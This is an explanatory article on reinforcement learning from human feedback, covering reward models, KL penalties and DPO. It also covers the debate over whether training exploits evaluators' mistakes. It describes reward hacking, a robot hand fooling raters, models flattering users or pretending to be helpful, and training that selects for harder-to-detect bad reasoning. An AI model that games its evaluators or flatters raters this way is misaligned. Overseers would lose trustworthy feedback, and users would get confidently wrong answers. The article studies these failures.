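# Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback as Optimization Against Its Own Evaluators

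## How human judgments become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model on people's opinions of its output. Developers use it mainly on large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models first learn to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) by training on an enormous body of text. They pick up grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning this way, but a model that continues text well does not necessarily answer questions well. Nobody has written a formula for a good answer that training could maximize, but people can compare two answers and say which they prefer. RLHF turns many thousands of these choices into a numerical score and then trains the model to produce answers that score highly.

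By 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all used RLHF on their main chat models (Casper, Davies and colleagues, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023). Users plainly like the results, but critics and defenders disagree about what else the training selects for. Critics say that it favors answers that look good to whoever scores them, and so finds answers that exploit the scorer's mistakes. Defenders reply that it mostly changes how often the model does things it could already do, and that developers have ways to keep the exploitation small. Much of the disagreement depends on details of the procedure, starting with what the score measures.

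### From comparisons to a reward model

Developers usually start preference training with a model that already answers questions tolerably well because they have trained it to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Here, "base model" means that starting model, and "policy" means the copy that preference training changes. For any prompt, the policy assigns a probability to every possible response, and it generates an answer by sampling from that distribution.

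Developers draw two or more responses to the same prompt and ask a person which is better. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual interface as a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", sometimes with a tie in the middle. Developers commonly discard the strength of the preference and keep only the winner. The responses should come from the model in training or a close relative, since phrasing differs between model families. Collecting this data is slow and expensive. A small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 and delivers in weekly batches over some six weeks, and buyers expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. Each label records only that the chosen response is better than the one shown beside it, as Lambert points out, and both may be wrong.

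People cannot score every response that a training run generates, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It is typically a language model whose final layer they have swapped for one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. The link between these numbers and people's choices comes from a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

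P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

If the two responses have the same reward, d is 0 and the formula gives 50%. A difference of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about a 73% chance that a rater prefers A. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Chess Elo ratings work the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings determines the predicted chance that one beats the other.

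Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Each comparison contributes a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual choice. Scoring the winner 1 point above the loser gives a loss of 0.31, while scoring it 1 point below gives 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it, and a reward of 5 is meaningful only relative to other rewards.

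The formula also treats all raters as having the same underlying preferences. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, that real raters differ in expertise, attention and values. Statisticians have proposed richer models, for instance with a reliability parameter for each rater, but someone then has to decide whether the reward should represent the preferences of the average person, each subgroup or the individual user.

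### Optimizing the policy

With a reward model in hand, developers train the policy to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt from the training set and y is a response that the policy generates to it. E stands for the average over such prompts and responses, so the first term is the expected reward. π is the policy and π₀ is the base model. KL(π ‖ π₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which measures how far the policy has moved from the base model. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the policy's responses, where π(y|x) is the policy's probability of response y given prompt x. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The weight β sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the base model.

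For example, suppose that on some prompt the policy gives only answers from the best-scoring tenth of the base model's distribution, in the same proportions as before. Each of those answers is now ten times as likely, so the divergence is log 10, or 2.3 nats. If β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.23, and the change improves the objective if it raises the average reward by more than that.

The KL penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect. Liu and colleagues warn that without it, the policy may drift far from the base model and exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of training on written grading criteria, did not use the KL penalty, but it reduced the reward for responses longer than 4,096 tokens in proportion to the excess, by up to half a point.

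Several algorithms can maximize the reward. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the main algorithm in early systems, updates the policy in small steps and needs an extra network to estimate how much reward to expect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now common, doesn't need that network. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and scores them, then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, gives a group size of 32 for reasoning tasks.

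In either case, the reward model commonly stays fixed while the policy changes. The reward model therefore has to score answers that are less and less like the ones people compared. Developers can collect new comparisons from the raters and repeat the cycle.

Two other, simpler procedures use the same comparisons. Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged. It draws n responses to a prompt, scores each with the reward model, and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n makes the search more intensive. The technique can also select training examples, and *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) reports that Meta used its reward model this way for Llama 3. Over six rounds, the reward model only filtered samples, and the policy was then trained on those that remained.

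Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. The derivation in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses the fact that the penalized objective has an exact solution, which ties a response's reward to how far the policy has raised its probability above the base model's. For two responses to one prompt, the difference in reward becomes

d = β · (log(π(A|x) / π₀(A|x)) − log(π(B|x) / π₀(B|x)))

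Developers can substitute this d into the Bradley–Terry formula and fit the policy directly to the comparisons, much as they would fit a classifier, without sampling from the policy during training. DPO still assumes that a single hidden score explains people's choices, and those choices remain its only information about what makes an answer good.

### True quality, human approval and learned reward

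Suppose a user asks for a function that counts the days between two dates. Response A has tidy comments and a confident explanation but ignores leap years. Response B is terse and correct. A rater with only a few minutes reads both without running them and picks A. After training on many such comparisons, the reward model gives A a score of 2.2 and B a score of 1.0, which means it predicts that 77% of raters would choose A. That prediction may be accurate even though A's function miscounts every interval that crosses 29 February.

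Response A has low true quality (how well it does what we want), but high human approval (how raters judge it) and a high learned reward (how the reward model predicts they would judge it). Casper and colleagues center their critique on the gap between true quality and approval. They argue that developers train reward models on approval because no ratings of actual desirability exist, and that a policy can exploit the difference.

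The learned reward can also differ from what raters approve of. A reward model may give a high score to an odd string of text, unlike anything in its training data, that any rater would immediately reject. More comparisons help with this kind of error, because raters who see the text will mark it down and the reward model will be trained on their judgments. More comparisons would not help with the leap-year function, because a thousand more hurried raters would choose it too, and training on their choices would push the reward model's score for it higher.

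Even a careful rater did not write the prompt and will not have to rely on the answer. Lambert calls the whole objective a proxy because it assumes that paid labelers in a controlled setting have similar preferences to the eventual users. "True quality" is also a simplification when users want different things, though they would disagree little about a function that counts days.

### Where human preference data stands in 2026

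Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long, and needed human judgments on less than 1% of what the agents did. They assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes even when the choice is easy. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the approach to summaries of Reddit posts, with 64,832 comparisons and a KL penalty meant partly to keep the policy near the kind of text that the reward model had seen. They also trained their labelers closely, because labelers in an earlier project had given high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions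 with human feedback*, built InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contract labelers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, on a set of some 33,000 prompts. Any two labelers agreed about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training data about 70% of the time. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

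In the InstructGPT recipe the reward came entirely from human comparisons, which is now rare. Lambert and Timbers trace the change. By 2024 open recipes ran supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek made that last stage the main part of training its model R1. In 2026 several developers train specialist models, each with its own mix of rewards, and merge them into a single student model. The student writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that the relevant specialist would have assigned to each token.

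Automatically checked rewards, usually called verifiable rewards, come from a program that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs code against tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book on post-training, recommends them wherever a task allows, because they cost almost nothing, return the same score every time, and give the policy fewer flaws to exploit than a learned reward model does. Tests would have caught the leap-year bug, but only if one of them covered an interval that includes 29 February, so the checker needs care as well. No program can decide whether advice is wise or a letter tactful, so Liu and colleagues treat verifiable rewards as a complement to human feedback.

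For open-ended tasks, many developers now write rubrics that break the quality of a response into explicit criteria. A language model judges the response on each criterion, and a formula combines the results into a single reward. People can inspect these criteria, whereas a reward model gives only a number. However, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) acknowledges that the method depends strongly on the judge. Rubrics can also be used alongside checkers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which combining checker rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions worked better than using either alone.

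A language model can also make the comparisons that people used to make, sometimes under a list of written principles. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) presents it as an answer to the cost of human annotation. Developers also use generative reward models, which are language models that write out an evaluation before they give a score. *GLM-5* combines these with fixed rules and conventional reward models, and describes the trade-offs among the three. Rules are precise but cover few cases. Conventional reward models give steady scores but are more open to reward hacking, in which a policy scores well without doing what the designers wanted. Generative reward models resist it better, but their scores are noisier. *GLM-5* also uses answers written by human experts as examples of style, because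 it found that training only on model-written text tends to make a model's writing verbose and formulaic.

Developers differ in how much human comparison data they still use in this mixture. For tasks without a checker, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a generative reward model that estimates how likely a response is to beat a fixed reference answer. Its developers trained it on curated preference pairs with essentially the Bradley–Terry loss, so the classic pipeline remains apart from the new type of reward model. DeepSeek moved further from that pipeline and, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), replaced conventional reward models for hard-to-check tasks with rubrics and a generative reward model that needs "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". The policy itself serves as that reward model, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answering. This saves a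 great deal of labeling, but because one network does both jobs, a blind spot in its answering may well carry over to its grading.

The leading American companies publish less about their mixtures. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) added a small share of synthetic conversations, written to test traits such as honesty and openness to correction, to what they call standard reinforcement learning data. They do not break that data down by source. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with all of its human preference data.

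## The case that training finds the evaluators' mistakes

Any evaluator, whether a person, a reward model, a rubric or a set of tests, will sometimes give a bad output a good score. Defenders of RLHF accept this, but critics think these mistakes matter more than they seem to, because training searches for outputs with high scores, including these. They take the argument from computer security, where engineers have long worried about inputs that almost never occur by chance but that an attacker could find.

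### Flaws that a search will find

*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a dialogue by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to be lethal by default. A security expert in the dialogue describes a program that accepts one kilobyte of input and misbehaves on 10¹⁰⁰ of the about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Someone who fed it a billion random inputs per second would not hit a bad one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program might find one. The other speaker concludes that the trouble is a clever opponent. The expert replies, "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." Anything that selects strongly for unusual states can reach states the designers never imagined.

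Preference training selects in this way. The evaluator takes the place of the program, and the policy's responses are the inputs. Suppose that one in 10,000 of a base model's answers contains an error that the reward model scores above every sound answer. A developer who reads 1,000 random answers has a 90% chance of seeing no such error. With the reward model's accuracy unchanged, best-of-10 sampling returns a bad answer 0.1% of the time, best-of-1,000 almost 10% of the time, and best-of-100,000 nearly always.

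Yudkowsky distinguishes security mindset from ordinary paranoia. An ordinarily paranoid programmer imagines attacks and blocks them one by one, for instance by encrypting the file of users' passwords and hiding the key. The computer can still decrypt the file, so an attacker may trick it into doing so. A better design stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form that can confirm a correct password but can't feasibly be turned back into one. The system's safety then no longer depends on keeping the file secret. Security mindset means looking for designs that remove a risky assumption instead of defending it. By this standard, a developer who notices that a policy flatters raters and responds by penalizing flattery has blocked one attack but left the risky assumption in place.

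MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, applies similar reasoning to human feedback. He writes that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". Random errors would largely cancel out over many comparisons, but a reward model that predicts raters well must also reproduce their regular errors, as with the leap-year function. Yudkowsky also points out that an AI that fools its operators gets the same reward as one that satisfies them. Training against a detector of bad thoughts similarly selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

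Yudkowsky is writing about machines much smarter than their operators, and his claim that maximizing human ratings would kill those operators assumes perfect maximization, which no current training run comes near. The point about regular errors doesn't depend on either assumption. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the work by Christiano and colleagues, describes a very simple system exploiting such an error. A robot hand was supposed to grasp an object while people compared video clips of its attempts. It learned to move into the camera's line of sight to the object, which looked like a grasp on video but wasn't one. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

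The robot hand exploited a mistake by the raters, but Christiano and colleagues also found a failure that involved no rater mistakes. In that experiment, the preference labels came from the true score of the video game Pong. When the reward model was trained only on comparisons made early in training, it learned only part of what the labels implied, and the agent sometimes avoided losing points but never scored any, repeating the same volley endlessly.

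### Why critics expect every learned evaluator to have exploitable inputs

Adam Gleave and colleagues at FAR AI, a safety research nonprofit, argue in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that the problem is general. Their best guess is that a moderately resourced attacker can exploit any current machine learning system that does a nontrivial task. Researchers showed in 2013 that tiny changes to an image could make an image classifier mislabel it, and a decade of work on defenses had not fixed this.

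The group's strongest evidence comes from the board game Go. Some of its members trained an adversary against KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97% of its games. Letting KataGo search for longer did not reliably help, since a later adversary still won 76% of games when KataGo searched 10 million positions. The researchers had expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit because they are trained to resist an opponent.

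A reward model has a harder job than KataGo in one respect, because the policy is trained to raise the reward model's score. Gleave and colleagues rate several alignment methods by the main AI system's ability and incentive to exploit its evaluator. They rate RLHF medium for ability and high for incentive, and its overall risk as high. Imitation learning gets a low-to-medium rating, because training a model to match examples doesn't reward it for exploiting an evaluator. They call these ratings subjective. They also note that the attacker might be only "a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD" (stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to adjust a network's weights). Reward models do have flaws that such a process could exploit. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments on summarizing Reddit posts, which the essay cites, reward models gave high scores to gibberish.

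The evidence from Go and image classifiers shows that exploitable inputs exist and that a dedicated search finds them, but not how often ordinary preference training finds them when it starts from a policy that writes sensible text and uses a KL penalty to limit drift from that policy. In a reply to readers' comments on *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, Gleave acknowledges that this penalty might turn out to be enough.

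### Which problems better methods could fix

Casper and colleagues make the critique most systematically. They list 23 problems and sort them by whether they arise in human feedback, the reward model, the policy, or the joint training of the reward model and policy. They call a problem tractable if better methods could address it within RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would require a method other than RLHF. They acknowledge that the boundary is not sharp. They classify 10 of the 23 problems as fundamental, including four of the five that concern the reward model.

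The robot hand is a tractable problem, since the raters could not see everything relevant, and the white lines are an example of a tractable fix. Casper and colleagues class people's inability to evaluate difficult work, and the possibility of misleading them, as fundamental problems. They also count the limits of each type of feedback as fundamental, and illustrate them with a small calculation. Suppose that action A is always worth 1 and action B is worth 10, but raters recognize B's value only 40% of the time and otherwise judge it worthless. They prefer A in 60% of comparisons, so a reward model trained on those comparisons ranks A higher, although even the value that raters do recognize in B averages 4. The reward model is therefore wrong before any policy has exploited it.

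Optimization then makes matters worse by moving the policy toward outputs that the reward model misjudges. Casper and colleagues warn that new comparisons may not correct this. If developers collect them from the policy's own outputs, features that the reward model overvalues become more common in the data, while those it undervalues disappear, so raters can no longer choose outputs that have them. Casper and colleagues also cite a proof by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that, under mild conditions, reward hacking is the default result of optimizing an incomplete proxy.

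This critique dates from 2023, when human comparisons supplied more of the reward than they do now. Wang, Tian and colleagues extend it to AI feedback and automatically checked answers in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). They propose that every evaluator compresses a complicated goal into a simple score, so different behaviors receive the same reward. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated argument that reaches the right answer may both earn full marks. Equal scores alone would not make training favor the fabrication, so the theory also depends on shortcuts being easier to find than honest work. That is probably true for some tasks and not others, and Wang and colleagues present their account as a hypothesis.

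### The argument in five premises

The critics differ in how much danger they see, but their common argument has this structure:

1. Some outputs that the evaluator scores highly are bad.
2. The policy can produce some of these outputs, given where it starts.
3. Training makes higher-scoring outputs more likely, whatever the reason for the score.
4. Some of the bad outputs within reach score higher than the good ones within reach.
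5. The KL penalty, fresh comparisons and other safeguards do not stop training from favoring them.

If all five premises hold, training makes the policy worse in those cases. The premise that training favors higher scores follows from the training objective, but the other four are empirical. Ample evidence shows that evaluators sometimes approve of bad outputs. Whether the policy can reach those outputs, and whether they score higher than good ones, depends on the task, the raters and the base model. Defenders of RLHF focus mostly on the safeguards.

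The critique doesn't depend on what the model wants. Best-of-n leaves the model unchanged, yet it can still select outputs that the evaluator mistakenly scores highly. In the robot hand example, training made the movements that won comparisons more frequent, and this didn't require any concept of a camera or a rater. A model that did try to obtain reward might search for mistakes more efficiently.

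### What selection does by itself

Critics often support the argument with Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about AI agents, distinguishes several mechanisms behind the law. The mildest, regressional Goodhart, needs only an imperfect correlation between the proxy and the goal. If you pick basketball players by height alone, they will probably play worse than their height suggests.

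A simple model shows how much damage this mechanism can do. Suppose an answer's score is the sum of its true quality and the evaluator's error. The two are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.414. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the expected largest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution:

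(0.2069 · ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

For n = 1,000 this gives 3.24, and multiplying by 1.414 gives an expected winning score of 4.58. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average each accounts for half of the winner's score, or 2.29.

| Answers drawn | Winner's expected score | Of which quality | Of which error | Quality with a perfect evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
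| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 | 4.87 |

Half of the apparent gain is illusory, and a developer who trusted the score would badly overestimate the answer's quality. But an answer with a quality of 2.29 is better than about 99% of what the base model produces, and drawing more answers keeps improving the result. Selecting the highest-scoring answer would still help with a much worse evaluator. If the evaluator's errors had three times the spread of true quality, the best of 1,000 answers would score 10.25. Only 1.03 of that would be quality, but the answer would still be better than average.

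*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) states that when quality (Q) and error (E) are independent and normally distributed, the share of an above-average score that reflects quality is Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E)). This share is always positive, so true quality should keep rising with the score. In the paper's experiments, true quality rose at first and then fell, so this kind of error could not have been the only reason that score and quality diverged.

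### What must be added to get harm

Selection alone therefore does not make outputs worse. The critics' argument also requires the evaluator's errors to have at least one of two properties. The errors may be heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme mistakes are rare but not exponentially rare, so the very highest scores increasingly reflect error rather than quality. Or the errors may be largest on worse answers, because looking good conflicts with being good.

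Picking the highest-scoring answer can lower quality if the evaluator overrates bad answers strongly enough. For example, if the error has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.8 with quality, the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers has an expected score of 4.35, made up of 5.80 from error and −1.45 from quality. Its expected quality is well below average, and it would be lower still if the search covered more answers.

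A developer would probably notice an evaluator this bad, because it prefers worse answers even in an ordinary sample. An evaluator is more worrying if it tracks quality well on typical answers but stops doing so on the unusual ones that training reaches, as the reward model with the one-in-10,000 flaw does. *Embedded Agency* calls this extremal Goodhart and warns that it is harder to anticipate because the change comes suddenly as optimization increases.

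Selecting outputs for high scores can lower their quality even when the evaluator's errors average zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), construct an evaluator whose errors have zero mean and the same variance at every level of quality. The expected quality of the selected outputs still falls without limit as the required score rises, because extreme errors are more common at some levels of quality than at others. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also drops the assumption that quality and error are independent. In one of its cases quality keeps rising with the score, while in another it falls toward the lowest possible value. Both papers use constructed distributions, so they show what can happen, but experiments are needed to measure how often human raters reward persuasive mistakes.

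### What a secure design would have to show

In an exercise from MIRI's dialogue, people judge a design by writing down their reasons for believing that the system is secure, then restating each one until it describes a fact instead of a hope, so that anyone can ask whether it is true. For example, "nobody can guess the password" becomes "every password has at least 50 bits of entropy" (it is as hard to guess as the results of 50 coin flips) and "no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses". Fifty coin flips have about 1.1 quadrillion possible results, so an attacker with a trillion guesses has less than one chance in a thousand of finding the password.

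A comparable argument for RLHF would state how far training can move the policy from the base model and show that, within that distance, no seriously harmful output outscores the good ones. KL divergence can measure the distance. The claim about outputs is much harder to support, because failing to find an exploit in testing is only weak evidence for it. Gleave and colleagues knew of no learned system performing a nontrivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack.

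A developer could instead try to make safety not depend on the claim that training won't find the evaluator's mistakes, just as hashing passwords makes security depend less on keeping the password file secret. Yudkowsky's rule is that nobody should build an advanced AI that runs a search that would do harm if it succeeded. Imitation learning comes closer to meeting this rule than RLHF does, but Gleave and colleagues note that it stops improving at around human level. They also suggest returning the policy to an earlier checkpoint and retraining it with an updated reward model. The evaluator would then only have to keep the same exploit from working repeatedly, which is much easier than preventing every exploit.

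Casper and colleagues instead recommend several layers of protection whose failures are uncorrelated. Yudkowsky accepts backups, but compares a stack of weak defenses to twenty amateur ciphers applied in sequence, which a professional would break in an afternoon. Casper and colleagues partly concede this difficulty, noting that many of RLHF's problems also affect the methods that might back it up.

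Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that he would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, so even he isn't demanding a proof. He wants a sound reason to expect that a design won't fail, and thinks current methods offer none.

Even this standard looks too strict, however, where a single error does little harm. Gleave and colleagues concede this with the example of an imaginary self-driving car. Its reward model gives +1 for reaching the destination, −10 for crashing, and, because of a flaw, +3 for circling the block whenever someone has stuck certain stickers on the road signs. A car trained on this reward wastes its passengers' time but does not injure them. One reader of the essay went further, arguing that a reward model only has to judge the current policy's outputs well enough until the next round of human feedback, and never has to withstand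 every attack. Gleave partly agreed, but worried that people might have to correct most exploits individually, in which case the number of labels could grow exponentially. He still called himself a relative optimist who thinks an improved form of RLHF might well be enough.

Security engineers also have a reason to care about errors that do little harm. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, treat any bug that could crash it as a critical hole, because a crash proves that they were wrong about how their code behaves. The circling car would show its designers that their reward did not measure what they thought it did. How much effort they should put into responding to that discovery depends on how much harm the next such mistake could do. For a chatbot whose answers people can check or ignore, the harm will often be small.

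## The case that preference training only reweights what pretraining learned

The robot hand that learned to fool its raters had no pretraining, so it started with no bias toward a real grasp over a staged one. A language model already gives most of its probability to fairly sensible text before preference training begins. Many defenders of RLHF think this difference matters more than the evaluator's flaws. In their view, preference training shifts probability toward the higher-scoring answers among those the model already gives, so an exploit that was extremely unlikely at the start will usually stay unlikely.

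Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) work out the mathematics behind this view in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They show that the exact solution of the penalized objective, which DPO also relies on, is a Bayesian update of the base model's probabilities, with the reward as evidence.

### Deriving the best policy

For a single prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

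where the sums run over all possible responses y. Now define a new distribution π* by multiplying each response's base probability by exp(r(y)/β), then dividing by the total, Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward in terms of π*:

r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z

Substituting this into the objective makes the π₀ terms cancel, which leaves

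J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Z depends on the base model, the reward and β, but not on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π* itself. Korbak and colleagues set β to 1 in their proof, while *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), a paper on black-box agents, keeps β throughout.

Without the penalty, the best policy would give the highest-scoring response every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward were perfect. A model asked for a poem would always write the single best one. They conclude that the penalty is part of what makes the objective sensible, and that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for describing the procedure.

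### The base model as prior, the reward as evidence

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence, then normalizes. In π*, the base model is the prior and exp(r(y)/β) acts as the likelihood. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β at 1, π* is then exactly the base model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. A developer could sample from it without any further training by drawing texts from the base model and keeping each one with the probability that it is inoffensive. The same method works for any reward with a maximum, because subtracting that maximum from every reward leaves π* unchanged and keeps exp(r(y)/β) at or below 1, so it can serve as the probability of keeping a text.

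The weight β determines how much the evidence counts. Halving β squares the likelihood, as if two independent judges had given the same verdict. A β of 0.1 counts the verdict ten times, which would be reasonable if ten judges with unrelated errors had agreed on it. The verdict comes from a single reward model, so a small β makes the policy far more confident than the evidence justifies.

### A flattering answer with a low prior

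Suppose someone asks a model to assess a business plan, and the base model has three possible responses. The first correctly points out that the plan underestimates costs, and has a probability of 0.30 and a reward of 1. The second is a dull summary of the plan, with a probability of 0.699 and a reward of 0. The third praises the plan and is wrong about the costs. It has a probability of only 0.001, but the reward model gives it a reward of 4.

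At β = 1, the sound response has a weight of 0.30 × 2.718 = 0.815, the dull one 0.699 × 1 = 0.699, and the flattering one 0.001 × 54.6 = 0.055. These add up to 1.569, so the flattering response gets 0.055 / 1.569, or 3.5%. Repeating the calculation for other values of β gives:

| β | Sound | Dull | Flattering but wrong | Average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 69.9% | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0 |
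| 2 | 41% | 58% | 0.6% | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 52% | 45% | 3.5% | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 12% | 51% | 2.40 | 3.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.2% | under 0.1% | 99.8% | 3.99 | 6.88 |

Moderate training helps here, raising the chance of a sound answer from 30% to 52%. A smaller β leads to overoptimization, where the average reward keeps climbing while sound answers become rarer.

The flattering answer starts out 300 times less likely than the sound one, but its reward is 3 points higher. It overtakes the sound answer when exp(3/β) exceeds 300, which happens when β falls below 0.53. In general, a bad response overtakes a good one when its reward advantage exceeds β times the logarithm of the ratio of the good response's base probability to the bad one's. Because of the logarithm, making the flattering answer another thousand times rarer would only lower the threshold for β from 0.53 to 0.24.

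The prior is much better at excluding gibberish. If each token in a 50-token string is a thousand times less likely than the token an ordinary answer would have in its place, the whole string is 345 nats less likely. Even at β = 0.1, it needs a reward advantage of about 35 to make up the difference. An advantage of 3 already means that 95% of raters would prefer it, so gibberish is unlikely to win unless the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. But the prior gives little protection against the ordinary ways people mislead each other, such as flattery, bluffing and confident mistakes, because these are common in human text and a model trained on it gives them fairly high probability.

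### From conditioning to personas

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, propose the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis", which is that a pretrained model remains a predictor after RLHF. Just as a prompt conditions the model's predictions on the beginning of a text, RLHF would condition them on the text being of a kind that earns a high reward. If so, people could reason about the model by asking what text it is predicting. The alternative is that RLHF produces an agent that pursues some goal, possibly by deceiving its trainers. Hubinger and colleagues consider the hypothesis plausible but uncertain.

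Even if preference training only conditions the pretrained model, the reward does not determine the condition. Rewarding helpfulness could yield a prediction of a very helpful AI or of "an AI pretending to be helpful", as they put it. If people reward a model for beautiful images, it might learn to predict a more beautiful world, or to predict the work of a sycophant who wants the rater's approval. The outcome depends on the base model and the training process.

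Hubinger and colleagues suggest setting the reward to the logarithm of a person's estimate of the probability that the output has the desired property, which gives the update a clear meaning. Failing that, they recommend a reward with an upper bound. In the business plan example, capping the reward at 1 would hold the flattering answer to 0.25% at β = 0.5, and to at most 0.33% however small β became. However, a sound answer and an excellent one would then receive the same reward.

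*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, develops a related idea. A pretrained model can simulate many characters, and the paper argues that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what kind of character would respond that way. This would explain why models trained to write insecure code, when the request doesn't mention security, later express a desire to harm people. The training makes a malicious character more probable. Training on the same code doesn't have this effect when the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, because an obliging character would write it too. By this logic, rewarding the flattering assessment of a business plan might make the model flatter more in general.

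Marks and colleagues judge a strict version of the theory, in which fine-tuning is simply conditioning, somewhat too strong for the evidence. In one experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message that offered two tasks and a coin flip to choose between them. Heads meant a probability puzzle and tails meant helping to poison a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over 50 variants of the message, the pretrained version typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. A model that only predicted what users write should not favor heads, so post-training had changed more than how the model writes the Assistant's lines. Marks and colleagues expect larger training runs to move models further from their pretrained versions, although they did not notice the persona model becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training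 grew substantially.

If the prior matters as much as the Bayesian account implies, changing it should change the trained model. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a 2026 study led by Korbak, tested this on a model the size of o4-mini. Before reinforcement learning, one copy was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well and another on 230,000 about AIs behaving badly, while a third skipped this step. All three then received the same training in reasoning, with no safety training. On questions resembling the documents, the copy trained on good behavior scored best and the copy trained on bad behavior scored worst, as expected. On most tests of ordinary conversation, those two copies scored about the same, and on tests of agents, the three did not differ significantly on average. This result is compatible with Bayesian updating, since enough evidence overwhelms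 any prior, but it weakens the hope that a well-behaved starting point will keep a heavily trained model well behaved. The experiment is preliminary and covers only one kind of document.

### Does training reach the optimum?

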